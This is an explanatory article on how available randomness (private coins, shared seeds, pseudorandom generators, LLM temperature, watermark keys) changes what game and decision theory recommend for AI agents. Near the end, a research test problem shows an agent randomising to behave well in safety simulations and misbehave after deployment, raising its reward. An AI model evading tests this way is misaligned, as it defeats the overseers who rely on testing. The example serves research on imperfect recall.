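# How assumptions about available randomness change what AI decision procedures recommend

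## No coins, private coins and shared seeds

Decision theory studies what an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Game theory extends this to cases where the result also depends on what other agents choose. Both sometimes recommend choosing at random. For example, a poker player should bluff on some bad hands and not others, and a penalty taker should not always shoot left. This advice assumes that the agent has a coin, meaning any device or process it can use to choose at random. A person can usually improvise one, but an AI agent is a program, and a program always does the same thing with the same input unless someone has given it a source of randomness. The agent's opponents may be able to run a copy of it, and a thousand instances of it may be using the same random number. What it should do can depend on facts about coins that most analyses leave unstated.

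### Two teammates and an adversary

A small game shows how much the available randomness can matter. Two teammates and an adversary each pick 0 or 1 at the same moment. The team wins if the teammates pick the same number and the adversary picks the other. The teammates can agree on a plan beforehand but cannot talk once play starts. If, in the worst case, the adversary knows the plan, what chance of winning can the team guarantee?

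Without a coin, the team has no chance of winning. Its plan always produces the same two numbers. If they differ, the team loses, and if they match, the adversary guesses the number. A cleverer rule for picking the numbers doesn't help, because an adversary that can work through the rule gets the same result.

With a private coin, each teammate can randomize without any other party seeing or predicting the result before acting. Suppose one teammate picks 1 with probability p and the other with probability q. If the adversary guesses 0, the team wins when both pick 1, which has probability pq. If the adversary guesses 1, the team wins with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The adversary knows p and q, so it makes the guess that gives the team the smaller chance. The product of the two probabilities is p(1 − p) times q(1 − q). Each of these factors is at most 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16 and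 the smaller probability is at most 1/4. The team can therefore guarantee no more than 1/4, which it achieves with two fair coins. Private coins also hide each teammate's choice from the other, so with fair coins their numbers fail to match half the time.

A shared seed, a random value that several agents hold in common, removes that problem. Here the teammates have the seed and the adversary does not. Both teammates pick its first bit, so they always match, and the adversary guesses right half the time, so the team wins with probability 1/2. The team cannot do better, because the chances that both pick 1 and that both pick 0 add up to at most 1, and the adversary can always guess the likelier number.

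*Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) derives the same values, 1/4 and 1/2, for a version in which the team wins if all three players match, which only swaps the adversary's labels. It also proves that a shared die is useless if the adversary can see it, because the team could have planned from the start on whichever result suits it best. A team with no other coin is therefore back at 0 if the adversary can see the shared seed.

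The loss from not sharing a seed grows with the size of the team. With k teammates, private coins guarantee only (1/2)^k, while a hidden shared seed still guarantees 1/2. *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019) calls this kind of shortfall the "defensive gap". Best play by a team that cannot correlate its choices is called the team-maxmin equilibrium. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) suggests security work as an application, where one agent directs several resources that cannot communicate.

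All of this depends on the adversary knowing the team's plan. If the adversary instead commits first to its odds of guessing each number, and the team learns them, the team can win at least half the time without a coin by having both members pick the number the adversary is less likely to guess.

### The basic terms

An *action* is an option available to an agent, such as picking 1. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. *Expected utility* is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so a team with a 1/4 chance of winning has an expected utility of 1/4.

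A *pure strategy* is a plan that names one action for each situation, for example "pick 1" or, over several rounds, "pick 1, then pick whatever the adversary guessed last time". A *mixed strategy*, such as "pick 1 with probability 1/2", is a probability distribution from which the agent draws its plan or action. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, pictures an agent with a drawer full of coins with different known biases. The agent adopts a mixed strategy by taking out a coin, tossing it and acting on the result.

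A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. The standard example is matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the loser would have won by showing the other face. If both toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy, and this is the game's only equilibrium. An equilibrium can be bad for some players. In the teammates' game, "both pick 1 and the adversary guesses 1" is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, and the team always loses. Neither teammate can gain by switching alone, because their picks would then not match.

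A *predictor* forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. For example, an adversary might work through the teammates' plan the night before and seal its guess in an envelope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the best-known case, Newcomb's Problem, in which an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both.

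Two theories of choice disagree about this problem. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value, conditional on choosing that act. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, the expected payoff is $990,000 conditional on taking one box and $11,000 conditional on taking both, so EDT recommends taking one. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the box contains, so CDT recommends taking both.

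### Four questions about a coin

The teammates' chances ran from 0 to 1/2 under one set of rules, with nothing changed except the coins. To work out what a coin is worth to an agent, an analyst needs to know:

1. Who can predict it?
2. Who else holds the same draw?
3. Is the draw fresh at each choice, or is it one fixed result that the agent reuses?
4. Can others see or predict that the agent is using a coin, and penalise that?

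Whether randomising helps an agent depends on whether a predictor can learn the outcome. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) imagine a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors by drawing each throw with probability 1/3, and an opponent who can simulate the robot before playing. If the simulation reproduces the robot's random number generator, the opponent learns the exact throw and wins every time. If it does not, the opponent learns only the probabilities, which give no advantage. Timing also matters. Zollman points out that an oracle may be able to read an agent's mind before a coin toss without knowing how the coin will land, but that the toss achieves nothing if the oracle is still reading after the agent has looked at the coin. Similarly, deciding at random when to bluff does not help a poker player whose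 face gives the bluff away.

Sharing a draw doubled the teammates' chances because they needed to match, but it would ruin the chances of a pair who needed to differ, such as two robots with the same program and the same seed, each trying to step out of the other's way. Randomness can also be partly shared. Brice and colleagues work out the game for three teammates, whose guaranteed chance is 1/8 with private coins, 1/4 if two of them share a die, and 1/2 if all three do. If instead each pair shares a die that the third teammate cannot see, the chance is about 0.278, which they achieve by each saying heads only when both of the dice they can see come up above a certain threshold. Brice and colleagues prove that no other strategy does better.

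Fresh randomness matters when the agent makes more than one choice. If the teammates play 100 rounds with a single shared bit, against an adversary who sees their numbers after each round, they have an even chance in round one and lose the other 99 because the adversary then knows the bit. A new shared bit each round keeps their chance at 1/2. A long random string drawn in advance works just as well if the team reads off an unused piece each time. Anyone modelling a longer game has to specify when the team can share randomness. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) notes that a modeller can allow this only at the start of the game or at every point in it.

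The last question is easy to forget because the usual set-up excludes it. *Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019) makes the exclusion explicit by requiring that an action be worth the same whether the agent chose it outright or a randomising device produced it. Other people do not always value the two equally. In an example of Zollman's, an acquaintance offers a large cookie and a small one, and thinks anyone who takes the large one greedy and anyone who takes the small one falsely modest, but approves of a guest who tosses a coin for it. The guest benefits only from being seen to toss the coin. Being known to randomise can also be the only reason an agent does worse. In the original statement of Newcomb's Problem, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will choose by a coin toss. An agent who tosses a fair coin against that predictor gets $1,000 half the time and nothing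 otherwise, however well hidden the coin's result is.

### Randomness that comes from a seed

Computers mostly simulate coin tosses with a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence of bits. Anyone who has the algorithm and the seed can therefore produce the entire sequence, including the part that the agent has not used yet. To everybody else, the sequence is supposed to look like coin tosses.

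Cryptographers have defined "look like" precisely. A generator passes if no efficient algorithm, given all the bits so far, can predict the next one with a chance noticeably better than 1/2. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, trace this definition to Blum and Micali. They credit Yao with proving it equivalent to the stronger-sounding requirement that no efficient algorithm can tell the output from truly random bits. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptography relies on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

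The word "efficient" matters in that definition because an opponent with unlimited computing power can exploit a short seed. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) describes how. The opponent lists every possible seed and the sequence of plays each would produce, crosses out the sequences that don't fit what it has seen, and bets each round on the play that most of the remaining sequences make next. Playing n rounds safely against such an opponent takes n truly random bits. With a 20-bit seed and 100 rounds, the opponent can win at least 0.8 of a penny per round on average, compared with zero against fair coins. An ordinary laptop could play this way, since there are only about a million 20-bit seeds. Each extra bit doubles the list, and no real machine could work through the list for a seed of a few hundred bits.

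Brice and colleagues quote the computer scientist Oded Goldreich, who calls randomness "subjective to the observer", and the teammates' game supports this. If the teammates share one good seed and a generator, they can play millions of rounds with a 1/2 chance of winning each, without sharing anything more. If the seed leaks, their chance drops to 0 in every later round, even though the bits are unchanged. The four questions therefore apply to the seed as much as to the bits. Two programs that start from the same seed get the same draws, and a program restarted from its old seed repeats its old choices. Language models also sample words with a seeded generator, and a setting called temperature controls how varied the choices are.

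### Why game theory takes the coin for granted

Textbook game theory assumes that players can randomise by any probability distribution they like. Nash's 1950 theorem that every finite game has at least one equilibrium depends on this assumption, which *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Hubáček and colleagues, 2017) calls "quite strong". If players cannot randomise, matching pennies has no equilibrium. The paper also reports a result of Halpern and Pass that rock-paper-scissors can lack an equilibrium even when players can randomise but lose some payoff by doing so.

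Many game theorists would reply that nobody has to toss a coin. Robert Aumann doubted that serious people settle important matters that way. In later work with Adam Brandenburger, he took each player to do something definite and read the probabilities in a mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty about it. Zollman describes this reading as something of a consensus among theorists who study players' beliefs. The reply also has mathematical support. In a simplified poker game that Zollman takes from Bellman and Blackwell, a player can bluff exactly as often as the optimal mixed strategy requires by bluffing on some of the losing cards and checking on the rest. The opponent cannot see the player's card, so the bluffs look random to the opponent.

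This is a fair defence for human players, who have hidden cards, private moods and histories that nobody else has recorded. It is much weaker for a program, because an opponent with a copy of the program and its inputs may know everything relevant and have nothing left to be uncertain about. Kovařík and colleagues observe that source code determines how an AI agent behaves, which can make it reliably predictable, though the agent may also have access to randomness that nobody simulating it can foresee. Whether it does depends on how it was built and deployed, which game theory cannot determine. An analyst who writes "each program picks 1 with probability 1/2" into the teammates' game has assumed two separate, hidden coins. If the programs have no coins and the adversary can run them, the team's chance is 0, not 1/4.

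## How random a deployed language model is

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and in ordinary use software picks each token partly at random. Most AI agents built on language models therefore have a source of randomness. But the agent does not set the odds, and turning off the random sampling does not make the agent completely predictable.

### Picking the next token

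The model itself is a long, fixed calculation. It takes the text so far and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A separate piece of software, the decoder, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The model then runs again with that token added to the text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, place the deliberate randomness in the decoder, because the scores contain none. The usual formula for the probabilities is

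p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

where z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, "left" with a score of 2 and "right" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "left" has probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. To pick, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and draws a pseudorandom number in that range. A draw below 0.73 gives "left" and any other draw gives "right".

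Changing the temperature changes the odds, by an amount that depends on the gap between the scores:

| Temperature | Chance of "left", scores 2 and 1 | Chance of "left", scores 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 98% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero, so decoders instead take the highest-scoring token every time. Engineers call this greedy decoding, and it uses no random draws.

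Temperature is a poor tool for setting up a mixed strategy, because it only moves the odds towards even or towards whichever token the model scores highest. In the table that token is "left", so no temperature makes "left" come up less than half the time, and a developer can't use temperature to get "left" one time in three. A temperature of about 0.91 produces "left" three times in four when the scores are 2 and 1, but 90% of the time when they are 3 and 1. The developer would have to know the scores in advance, and they can change whenever somebody rewords the prompt.

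Many decoders also cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The decoder then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This can remove a rare action that a mixed strategy needs. If a tax agency's model gives "audit" a probability of 0.5% and "skip" 99.5%, a top-p of 0.99 keeps only "skip", and the agency never audits anyone.

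### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The same decoder produces the reasoning and the answer, so most of the randomness has already entered by the time the model reaches its answer. The overall chance of answering "left" is the average of the chance of "left" given each possible chain, weighted by how likely that chain is. If a chain ends with "so left is better", the chance of "left" given that chain is close to 1. If 70% of chains end that way and the rest favour "right", the model answers "left" about 70% of the time, although its final step looks nearly certain on every run.

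An analyst should therefore look at how often the agent's arguments favor each option, because that determines the split. Sharpening or flattening the odds of the last token would do very little. The reasoning also settles the choice before the agent acts, so anyone who can read it beforehand already knows the result.

A model's sampled chains of reasoning often all lead to the same decision. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had models play a version of matching pennies in which equilibrium play means choosing each of two actions half the time. The weights of one model, Gemma 4 31B, are public (weights are the numbers that training produced), so Foster could run it at a temperature of 1 with no tokens cut off. In the versions of the game with one enlarged prize, the model chose the same action after reasoning in all 40 replies on 65 of 72 prompts. The other action may still have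 had some chance of being chosen, but if that chance had been above about 7% on a given prompt, 40 identical choices would occur less than one time in twenty. The decoder made a fresh draw for every token of reasoning in those replies, and none of the draws changed the decision. Foster also found that no tested model reliably kept to stated odds without an outside source of random numbers.

In other tasks a single draw matters a great deal. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent whose next token might begin a request to look up an order or to pass the case to a human. Each request returns different information, which is added to the text for the next step, so the runs diverge further. The agent randomises over refunds because its decoder samples, not because anyone decided that it should.

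### Temperature 0 on a shared server

A developer who wants no randomness would naturally set the temperature to 0. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* notes that test suites and evaluations rely on this setting to give the same output every time.

The same 2026 paper reports that in practice a prompt can still produce different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or with other requests.

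The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. A language model's scores are computed from a huge number of such sums.

The order of addition depends on how busy the server is, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* and *LLM-42* (2026) both explain. To save time, a server batches requests that arrive together. In a large batch, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can compute one request's whole sum. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum across several cores and combines the parts. The same prompt therefore gets slightly different scores at different times of day.

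Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. It received 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

The company then rewrote the GPU routines so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size, a property it calls batch invariance. For example, the usual routine might divide a sum over 1,000 items into four parts of 250, then use a different number of parts when the load changes. The new routine always uses three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the new routines, all 1,000 replies were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26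 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some improvement.

Hardware and number format can change a model's output, as well as batch size. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes, and they repeated this in different number formats. In BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's text differed across the set-ups on over 90% of the problems in one maths benchmark. In the 32-bit format FP32, that fell to 2.2%. On a harder set of 30 competition problems, the model's BF16 accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across set-ups, or nearly three problems. The length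 of its replies to a given problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens.

FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This method uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of problems with differing outputs below 3.4%.

### What the noise is worth as a coin

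An agent's output can still vary at temperature 0, but this variation is almost useless for choosing at random, because rounding changes a greedy choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run, then 46.64% and 46.65% on another, so the top token changed from "know" to "have". A shift of three points would not change the top token in a 73–27 split. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) likewise notes that most of these tiny variations leave the top token unchanged.

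In the Feynman test, an agent whose decision came at the 50th token would have made the same decision in all 1,000 runs. If the decision had come at the 103rd token, the agent would have made the rarer of two choices in one run out of 125. Nobody could have worked out either figure from the prompt, and a change in the server's load could change both.

It is also unclear who can predict this variation, and the sources disagree about what causes it. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU, whose timing an outsider would struggle to predict. Thinking Machines rejects this as the main explanation for language models. It ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time, and it argues that a server given exactly the same set of requests returns the same results. The test is good evidence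 for that view, at least for the common routines. If Thinking Machines is right, the provider could in principle work out the result from its records of each batch, and an opponent might influence it by sending requests to the same server. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that an attacker could also use the variation to learn about a provider's hardware, batch size or load.

The noise makes the agent harder to predict. A predictor that runs its own copy at temperature 0 will usually get a short, clear-cut answer right, but after thousands of tokens of reasoning, the copy may reach a different conclusion from the agent's. For most purposes, an analyst can model such an agent as playing a pure strategy with a small, unknown chance of error.

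### Who can replay a run

Someone can reproduce a run exactly even when the model samples at a higher temperature. Hydari and Iqbal list the conditions: the same weights, prompt, decoder and settings, the same state of the random number generator, and arithmetic that matches to the last bit. Two copies that meet these conditions compute the same probabilities and draw the same number, so they pick the same token. They then have the same text and generator state, so the next token matches too, and so on until the reply ends. Replaying a run of an agent that uses tools also requires giving it the same search results, database entries and clock times.

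Matching the arithmetic is the hardest condition for an outsider to meet. A small rounding difference changes the output of a seeded run when a draw falls between the old and new boundaries. If rounding moves the boundary between "left" and "right" from 0.731 to 0.730, this affects one draw in a thousand, so it is rare for a single choice but likely over a long reply. Batch-invariant routines remove the effect of server load, but their results still depend on the type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents routines that give bit-identical results on different GPU types, so a replay may no longer require the original type.

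Who meets these conditions depends on how the developer deployed the model. With an open-weight model, an opponent may already have the weights and be able to guess the prompt, so the secrecy of the coin depends on the seed. With a closed model, the provider has the weights and controls the hardware, and a customer normally does neither. An outsider can still send the same prompt 1,000 times and estimate a 73% chance to within about three percentage points, but this doesn't reveal the result of the next draw.

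### Draws that depend on a secret key

Some providers now replace part of the decoder's randomness with a secret key. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a hidden pattern that lets a key holder test whether Claude probably wrote a text. When several next words would do equally well, the key and a few preceding words now determine the choice, instead of an ordinary random number generator. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 as models that carry the watermark.

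Claude's method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and uses for Gemini. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a tournament. In the simplest case, the decoder draws two candidate tokens from the model's usual probability distribution. A function of the key and the last four tokens assigns each possible token a 0 or a 1, and the candidate with the higher number wins.

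In the earlier 73–27 choice, if the key favours "left", then "left" wins unless both candidates are "right", which gives it a 93% chance. If the key favours "right", "left" wins only when both candidates are "left", which has a 53% chance. If the key gives both tokens the same mark, the chance stays at 73%. The average over all keys is also 73%, so a person without the key sees the usual odds. The choice is more predictable to a person with the key, and becomes more so with extra rounds, of which Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 in total.

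The watermark also makes draws in different conversations less independent. Suppose a user asks for a coin toss in 100 separate conversations, and each reply reaches the words "the coin landed on". If those words are the four tokens that determine the keyed seed, all 100 replies use the same seed for the next token, and the tosses will tend to land the same way. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the configuration they use reduces variety between responses. Anthropic does not give the number of preceding words its own version uses, so the size of this effect in Claude is unknown. The effect would be largest for near-even choices, where an agent most needs randomness.

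### Which settings developers can still change

Users of leading hosted models increasingly can't follow the advice to "set the temperature to 0". According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Claude Fable 5.1, another recent model, requires users to set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* model card. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values.

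OpenAI began restricting the temperature setting earlier. A developer reports in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that the small GPT-5 models accepted only the default value of 1, while the chat version of GPT-5 accepted other values. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept a temperature only when reasoning effort is set to "none". In 2026 tests that included the newer GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, Foster used a temperature of 1 wherever the provider accepted the setting. Foster also notes that providers do not disclose all their decoder settings. The documentation for Kimi, a Chinese model family, lists temperature as fixed for one model and gives adjustable defaults for others.

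Developers who use these models can turn off the model's own randomness or adjust its probabilities only by changing the prompt. They can add another source of randomness by giving the agent a random-number tool, or have ordinary code make the choice instead of the model.

Some services still accept a seed. Cohere accepts a temperature and a seed, and tells developers that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, though model updates may break this. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models, also accepts a seed but does not guarantee the same result on all of them. A seed makes testing easier, but an opponent who obtains the prompt, settings and seed from a log can also send the same request and probably see the agent's choice, without having the model's weights.

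## Deciding alone: when a coin helps

Suppose an agent faces no opponent and no predictor. It doesn't know everything about the world, but nothing reacts to how it decides. In most problems of this kind, a short calculation proves that a coin doesn't help. The proof fails if the agent forgets where it is or must keep to a limit on average cost.

### The averaging argument

Icard imagines a driver approaching a stop sign on an empty road. Suppose stopping means a loss of 1.1 in time and wear. Driving through risks a fine worth 20, and the chance that a police officer is watching is 0.1, so the average loss is 2. The driver should stop. Tossing a fair coin to decide gives an average loss of 1.55, halfway between the two, which is worse than stopping.

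The general proof is only slightly longer. The expected utility of an action a_i is

EU(a_i) = sum_s P(s) U(a_i, s)

where s runs over the possible states of the world. If the agent picks each a_i with probability r_i, its expected utility is

r_1 EU(a_1) + r_2 EU(a_2) + ... + r_n EU(a_n)

The r_i add up to 1, so this is an average, and an average can't exceed its largest item. It equals the largest only if every action the agent might pick is tied for best. The agent may then toss a coin to break the tie, but picking the first tied action on the list does just as well.

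Each a_i can also be a complete pure strategy for a long series of choices. An agent that draws one at the start and sticks to it gets an average of what the pure strategies would earn. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, point out that this holds however bad the agent's memory is.

People don't find the argument obvious. Suppose somebody has to guess the colours of cards drawn at random from a mix that is 70% blue and 30% red. Guessing blue every time is right 70% of the time. Guessing blue on 70% of cards and red on the rest feels more natural to many people, but it is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A language model that gives "blue" a probability of 70% and samples at a temperature of 1 makes the same mistake.

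The proof assumes that P(s) doesn't depend on how the agent chooses, which can be false when there are opponents or predictors. Two other assumptions can fail even when the agent is alone. One is that some mix of pure strategies can reproduce any random behaviour, which can be false if the agent forgets things. The other is that the agent is allowed to use the best pure strategy, which can be false if its average cost is capped.

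### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, another driver sits in a bar late at night, planning the trip home. The road has two junctions. Leaving at the first leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. Leaving at the second leads home, for a payoff of 4. Never leaving leads to a motel, for a payoff of 1. The junctions look the same, and the driver can't remember on reaching one whether they have already passed the other.

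Without a coin, the driver has only two pure strategies, "leave" and "continue", and neither gets the driver home. "Leave" means leaving at the first junction, for a payoff of 0, and "continue" means ending up at the motel, for a payoff of 1.

Now suppose that the driver makes a fresh draw at each junction and continues with probability p. The chance of getting home is p(1 − p) and the chance of reaching the motel is p², so the expected payoff is

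4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The driver then gets home on two trips in nine.

| What the driver has | Best plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No coin | Always continue | 1 |
| One draw, reused at both junctions | Always continue | 1 |
| A fresh toss of a fair coin at each junction | Continue on heads | 1.25 |
| A fresh draw with any odds the driver likes | Continue with probability 2/3 | 1.33 |
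| One bit of memory | Continue, then leave | 4 |

Reusing a draw doesn't help because the driver then does the same thing at both junctions. The payoff is 1 if the draw is "continue" and 0 if it is "leave", so it averages p, which is at most 1. Likewise, a program that runs once at each junction with the same seed and the same input gains nothing from having a random number generator.

The odds also matter. A fresh draw beats having no coin only if p is between 1/3 and 1. A language model that samples "continue" 73% of the time would earn 1.32, nearly the best possible. If it instead sampled "leave" 73% of the time, it would earn 0.86 and would do better with no randomness.

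A pseudorandom generator that keeps running from one junction to the next does supply fresh draws, but its internal state differs between the junctions, so the machine as a whole contains a record of how far the driver has got. A designer can exploit this by choosing a seed whose first draw is "continue" and whose second is "leave", and restarting the generator from that seed on every trip. The driver then gets home every time. We should expect such a seed from the averaging argument, since 4/3 is only the average over all seeds.

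### Kuhn's theorem and perfect recall

Game theorists call a plan that makes a separate random draw at each decision point a *behavioural strategy*. They usually reserve "mixed strategy" for a single draw over complete plans at the outset. In most of game theory the difference doesn't matter. Harold Kuhn proved that if an agent has perfect recall, every behavioural strategy produces the same outcome probabilities as some mixed strategy, and vice versa.

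Perfect recall means that the agent never loses information it once had, including what it did. Piccione and Rubinstein define it through the agent's experience, the sequence of situations it has met and actions it has taken. The agent has perfect recall if its experience is the same at any two points it can't tell apart. The driver lacks perfect recall because it can't tell the two junctions apart, even though its experience is "a junction" at the first and "a junction, continued, a junction" at the second.

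Tossing a coin, at any stage, doesn't help an agent with perfect recall. By Kuhn's theorem, fresh draws along the way amount to a single draw at the outset, and by the averaging argument, a single draw never beats the best pure strategy. Without perfect recall, fresh draws and a single draw can each produce outcomes that the other cannot, as *Application of the EWL protocol to decision problems with imperfect recall* (2010) notes. Fresh draws sometimes get the driver home, which no single draw can do. But an agent that picks left or right, forgets its pick and then picks again can use a single draw to get left-left half the time and right-right half the time, whereas separate draws would sometimes give it a mismatch.

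Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following earlier work by Isbell, that a coin can beat every pure strategy only if the agent is *absentminded*, meaning that it can pass through the same situation twice in one run without knowing. If an agent forgets other things but meets each situation at most once, its expected payoff is linear in the probabilities it uses in that situation. It can therefore move all the probability to the best action there without losing anything, then do the same for the next situation, until no randomness is left. The driver's payoff contains p² because the same p applies twice, so the payoff can be highest at a p between 0 and 1.

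Even an absentminded agent may not benefit from a coin. If the motel were worth 2 instead of 1, the expected payoff would be 4p − 2p², which is highest at p = 1, so the driver should always continue.

### Changing the plan at the junction

Piccione and Rubinstein presented the driver as a paradox because the best plan seems wrong once the trip is under way, even though the driver has learned nothing unexpected. Suppose the plan is to continue with probability 2/3. Over many trips, the driver meets the first junction every time and the second on two trips out of three. The chance that any given junction is the first is therefore 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6. If the driver holds that figure fixed and recalculates the best probability of continuing for the rest of the trip, the answer is 1/3.

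The calculation is suspicious because the 0.6 came from the old plan. *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), a reply in the same journal, argues that the considerations differ between the bar and the junction but that no paradox results. Piccione and Rubinstein describe one resolution, in which the driver reconsiders only the present choice and assumes that any choice at the other junction follows the plan. Leaving now gives an expected payoff of 0.4 × 4, or 1.6. Continuing gives 0.6 × 2 for the case where this is the first junction, plus 0.4 × 1 for the case where it is the second, which also comes to 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

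Because of this tie, the averaging argument still holds at the junction, where leaving, continuing and tossing a coin all look equally good. But a driver who always breaks the tie the same way earns 0 or 1 instead of 4/3. An analyst who checks an agent's choices one at a time could conclude that the coin is useless and remove it, and the agent would do worse.

### Why an AI agent might forget

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why AI agents can be absentminded even though computers have plenty of reliable memory. Privacy rules may forbid an agent to store what it learns about people. Many instances of one program may act without being able to communicate, and an analyst may want to treat them as a single agent. A developer may also test an agent in simulations that it can't distinguish from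 real use.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built test problems from such cases. One type is based on a medical system that looks for blood donors and has to delete what it learned about anybody unsuitable. Suppose one of ten people is suitable and the system can make ten enquiries. Without a coin, it asks the same person every time because it never remembers having asked, so its chance of finding the donor is 10%. If it picks someone at random each time, the chance is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, compared with 100% for a system that remembers whom it has asked.

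Another of their problems concerns safety testing. An agent gets a reward of 10 for misbehaving after deployment and 1 for behaving well. Before deploying it, a tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5 and, if the agent behaves well, a second one with probability 4/5. An agent that misbehaves in a simulation gets 0 and is never deployed. Without a coin, the agent does best by always misbehaving, for an average reward of 2, because the tester runs no simulation one time in five. With a fresh random draw for each decision, it does best by behaving well about 55% of the time, for an average of 2.43. The chance that it is deployed rises from 20% to 48%, and the chance that it is deployed and then misbehaves rises from 20% to about 22%.

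The agent gains only if the draws in the simulation differ from those in deployment. With the same seed and input in both, it can't earn more than 2.

### Coins in place of memory

Icard gives two reasons why randomising can make sense for an agent whose choice doesn't affect the state of the world. One is that thinking takes time. When an agent has to act and the best option it has found so far involves tossing a coin, it should toss the coin, even if more thought would have found something better. Icard calls this reason banal but unassailable. The other is that memory is finite, which applies even to an agent that needs no time or effort to work out the best course of action.

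In the stop sign example, suppose the driver will meet 35 signs, and that wear on the car compounds, so that stopping K times costs 1.1^K in total. Skipping a sign still costs 2 on average. Always stopping costs 28.1 and always skipping costs about 70. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip three, which costs 27.1, but the driver has to keep count. A driver who remembers nothing can skip each sign with probability 0.1, which costs 27.4 on average. Randomizing therefore achieves most of the saving that memory would allow.

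Icard also gives an example from statistics, in which an agent must work out which of two coins it is watching. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 90%. The agent has only two memory states, one for each guess. Without randomness, its best strategy is to guess the 99% coin at first and switch permanently when it first sees tails. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but only 57% after 200, because even the 99% coin eventually lands tails. By 500 tosses it is hardly better than chance.

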